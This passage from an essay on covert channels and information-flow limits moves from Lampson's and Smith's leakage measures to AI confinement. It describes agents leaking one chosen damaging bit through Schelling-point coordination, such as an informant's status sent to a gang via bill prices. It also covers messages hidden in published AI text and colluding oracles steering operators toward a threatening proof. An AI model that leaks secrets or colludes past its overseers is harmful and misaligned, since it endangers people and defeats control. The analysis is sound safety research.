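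Lowering the capacity can also hinder legitimate use. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which a user's update goes through only if every user with higher clearance agrees. A program with access to secrets can send a 1 by refusing and a 0 by agreeing. Suppose 13 other users also vote, and the system makes users refuse at random to disguise the signal. With a refusal rate of 10%, their model gives a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt instead of 1, but an honest update takes nearly five attempts on average. At 30%, the capacity falls to 0.005 bits and the average rises to 211 attempts. Lipner thought a more severe version of this drawback unreasonable.

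### Two programs that leak about 33 bits

Volume can mislead even when nobody is choosing what to leak. In 2009, Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, compared two short programs that handle a secret number. If the secret is a 256-bit key, and all keys are equally likely, they work as follows:

- Program A publishes the whole key if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise publishes the number 1.
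- Program B always publishes the last 33 bits of the key.

An observer is much more likely to learn the whole key from A than from B, even though A leaks slightly less on average. A reveals the entire key when it is a multiple of 8, which is one time in eight, and almost nothing otherwise, so it reduces the observer's uncertainty by an average of 32.17 bits. B's average is 33 bits, but an observer of B who tries to guess the key has one chance in 2²²³, or about one in 10⁶⁷.

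Smith proposed instead measuring how much the output improves an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Each doubling of the chance counts as one bit. Program B still leaks 33 bits by this measure, while program A leaks about 253, because A's output raises the chance from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to about 1 in 8.

The example is less damaging to Lampson's proposal than it looks, because he wanted to limit a channel's capacity, which is its largest average leakage over all distributions of keys, not its leakage when all keys are equally likely. Program A can publish about 2²⁵³ different values, so its capacity is also about 253 bits, and a limit of 40 bits would have ruled it out. Smith proved that the two measures agree for programs like these, but wondered whether this was a coincidence.

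But no single number ranks every leak correctly. A third program, which publishes all but the last three bits of the key, also leaks 253 bits by Smith's measure, and always leaves the attacker with eight candidates. The third program is clearly worse than A if the attacker can try several keys. If one wrong try sets off an alarm, A may be worse, because its output shows attackers whether they have the whole key.

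### The most damaging bit

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limits on capacity lose much of their value when the programs at both ends can reason. The argument starts from Lampson's bill:

1. Suppose the billing routine is too complicated, or too secret, for the customer to run. The customer can check only that a bill is roughly plausible, so masking is impossible.
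2. The customer can still limit the leak. The owner learns at most the capacity of the bill multiplied by the number of bills.
3. Now suppose the service and the owner can both reason, and know much the same things about the world. They can then use *Schelling points*, choices that stand out to people who can't consult each other. Two people who have to meet in a strange town without agreeing on a place might both try the railway station.
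4. If one fact in the data is far more damaging than the rest, it stands out in the same way. The service expects the owner to look for it, and the owner expects the service to send it.
5. The channel doesn't have to carry any explanation of which fact this is. It carries only the answer, which may be a single bit.

The limit in step 2 remains correct throughout. What fails is the inference that a small leak does little harm.

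Suppose a police force uses an outside firm's AI agent to summarise a 10,000-bit file on a member of a gang. One of those bits records whether he is a police informant. The firm secretly works for the gang, but when it supplied the agent, nobody at the firm knew what the police would use it for. The police allow only two prices, $100 and $101, so each bill carries at most one bit.

If the agent leaked one bit of the file at random, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that it was the informant bit, and the gang wouldn't know which bit it had received. But an agent that considers what the gang most wants to know would send the informant bit. The gang reasons the same way and reads $101 as "yes". The agent has leaked 0.01% of the file, as much as the police allowed, and the man may be killed. Halving the capacity would hardly help, because the agent could send the same answer over several bills.

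The coordination could fail if the gang thought the bill referred to the man's address, or read $100 as "yes". Schroeder de Witt cites research in which language models reliably settle on the same conventions in coordination games. But preliminary work suggests that whether independent agents can agree on a scheme depends on shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge.

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would make it safe to infer limited harm from limited leakage:

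- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact available to them.

Ordinary limits often meet the last condition when the harm is spread over many bits, as with a large customer database. A single yes-or-no fact is much harder to protect. If the gang thinks there is an even chance that the man is an informant, the fact has an entropy of one bit. If only one member in a thousand is an informant, the entropy is 0.011 bits, and the police would have to keep the total leakage below that.

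The channel with the 49% error rate leaks that many bits in a fraction of a second, although the gang would need longer to be confident of the message. If the agent repeated its signal for 35 seconds, the gang would misread it about once in 10,000 times, and about nine in ten of the people the gang identified as informants would really be informants.

Not every ordinary program meets the condition that the sender is not strategic. Schroeder de Witt argues that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to an arbitrary fragment of a record, which is true of a program that leaks by accident. But in Lampson's problem, the program's owner supplied it and could have written it to leak one chosen fact, such as whether the customer is about to go bankrupt.

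Choosing a damaging bit to leak was always possible in Lampson's problem. A strategic agent can make that choice without instructions after it has seen the data, including data its supplier never anticipated. Customers can partly protect themselves by withholding the most dangerous fields, as Lampson's cautious customer would. This fails if the agent needs those fields or can infer them from the rest of the file.

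### What one bit can do at most

Researchers who measure information flow had already distinguished leakage from harm, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges. They use a *gain function*, which gives how much an attacker gains from each action for each possible value of the secret. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) defines leakage as the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's best expected gain after seeing the output to the best expected gain before.

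This makes it possible to prove a limit on what one bit can do. Suppose the attacker will take action *a* on receiving "yes" and action *b* on receiving "no", and that gains are never negative. Write G(*a*) for the expected gain from always taking *a*, and G\* for the best expected gain without any message. Then

$$\text{expected gain with the message} \;\le\; G(a) + G(b) \;\le\; 2G^*$$

The first step holds because the attacker takes one of the two actions whatever the secret is, and adding the gain from the other can't lower the total. The second holds because neither action can have a higher expected gain than the best single action. One bit therefore at most doubles the attacker's expected gain, and by the same argument *b* bits multiply it by at most 2ᵇ.

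*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) gives the general result, nicknamed the "miracle" theorem, which holds for every gain function and for noisy channels too. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) proves a similar bound for attackers who want to learn any function of the secret, which would include whether someone is an informant.

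For noisy channels, the theorem uses a stricter measure than Shannon's capacity. Each use of the channel with the 49% error rate counts as 0.029 bits by this measure, about a hundred times its capacity. Engineers who have limited only a channel's capacity therefore can't apply the doubling rule directly to that limit.

Schroeder de Witt distinguishes the new problem from this research because there the modeler specifies what the attacker wants, whereas strategic agents choose for themselves what to send. The theorem still largely applies, because it holds for whichever gain function the agents choose. A limit on leaked bits limits harm, but only relative to what the attacker could already achieve.

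One leaked bit can at most double the chance of guessing a secret, so how well this limit protects the secret depends on how easy it was to guess beforehand. For a 256-bit key, one bit raises the chance from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to 1 in 2²⁵⁵, which is still hopeless. But if a gang already thinks there is a 50% chance that a man is an informant, one bit can make the gang certain.

The theorem also requires that gains are never negative, but real attackers often have something to lose. Suppose that only one gang member in a thousand is an informant and that killing a loyal member harms the gang. Without a leak, the gang's best choice is to do nothing, and its expected gain is zero. One leaked bit lets it kill only the informants and expect a positive gain. That increase can't be expressed as a multiple of the original gain, and informants who would have been safe are killed. Schroeder de Witt's warning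 is therefore right for cases like this, even though the mathematical results on leakage support capacity limits more than the note suggests.

Schroeder de Witt also expects more capable AI to help the agents more than their overseers, because it mostly helps overseers monitor channels and reduce their capacity, while it helps agents find the bit that matters. But capable overseers could also look for the most damaging facts in advance and keep them away from the agent, which limits the harm directly. Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems so that any remaining communication can't cause unacceptable harm, but acknowledges that nobody has well-developed tools for controlling what agents treat as common knowledge.

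### A reader who isn't an accomplice

Strategic confinement needs a sender and a receiver who are trying to cooperate. They might be two copies of the same AI, or an agent and the criminals who supplied it. The argument applies less well when the only person who sees the output is an operator who wants to keep the AI confined.

Such an operator isn't looking for hidden signals and is usually entitled to the data, so there is nothing to select using the shared sense of what matters.

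A few leaked bits can still do harm if the operator passes them on. If a laboratory publishes text written by an AI, a copy of the AI elsewhere could look for a message hidden in the wording. There are then two cooperating parties again, with the laboratory unknowingly carrying the message between them, and Schroeder de Witt's argument applies in full.

The operators may also act on the answer. A tight limit on bits helps here because it lets them plan for every possible answer beforehand. If the answer is yes or no, they can decide what they will do in either case, so the AI can only choose between two courses they have already considered. Five bits allow 32 possible answers, which is still a manageable list, but 20 bits allow more than a million, and nobody will read them all. A single "yes" is also too short to persuade the operators with an argument or a threat.

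paulfchristiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a post on LessWrong, proposed a scheme of this kind. A dangerous AI tries to prove a theorem and hands its proof to an automatic filter. The operators never see the proof, because even a valid one might contain a hidden threat. The filter tells them only whether the AI succeeded.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) generalises the idea to a *low-bandwidth Oracle*, which must choose from a list of answers the operators believe to be safe. If the operators want to allow free text, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages, but nobody has a reliable way to make that estimate.

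Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions whose answers can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the operators ask whether a certain bank will fail this month, and publish the reply. If the Oracle answers "yes", frightened customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The Oracle has sent only one bit, to operators who did not want to help it. The harm depends on what the operators agreed to do with that bit, and they could have foreseen it by asking what would follow from each answer.

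Small answers can also add up to a large one. In the LessWrong scheme, the operators can recover a whole proof by asking one fresh AI after another whether a proof of a given length exists, whether one begins with 0, whether the next digit is 0, and so on. Each question has one correct answer, which is meant to prevent the AIs from choosing a proof with something hidden in it. A commenter estimated that this would take about twice as many AIs as the proof has digits.

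Yudkowsky objected that the AIs might cooperate without contact, by predicting one another and settling on a Schelling point. For example, several AIs could claim to have found no short proof, to steer the operators towards a longer one that contains a threat. This is strategic confinement in which all the cooperating parties are senders, so it doesn't need a willing human.

paulfchristiano replied that the operators would punish every AI that failed to produce a proof. An AI that cares more about avoiding its own punishment than about anything later AIs could do for it has no reason to make the sacrifice. He conceded that the scheme would be insecure if the AIs had other preferences. Its safety therefore depends on what the AIs want, as well as on how many bits each may send.

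Armstrong and O'Rourke accept a similar dependence by requiring that an Oracle care only about the reward for its current answer. If the operators use several Oracles, they should check and reward each answer before asking the next question. Suppose the operators think any five-bit message is safe, but need ten bits to choose among 1,024 possible answers. They can ask two Oracles for five bits each if they can verify the first half before requesting the second. Otherwise, the Oracles might cooperate, and the operators have to judge all 1,024 combinations as if one Oracle had sent them.
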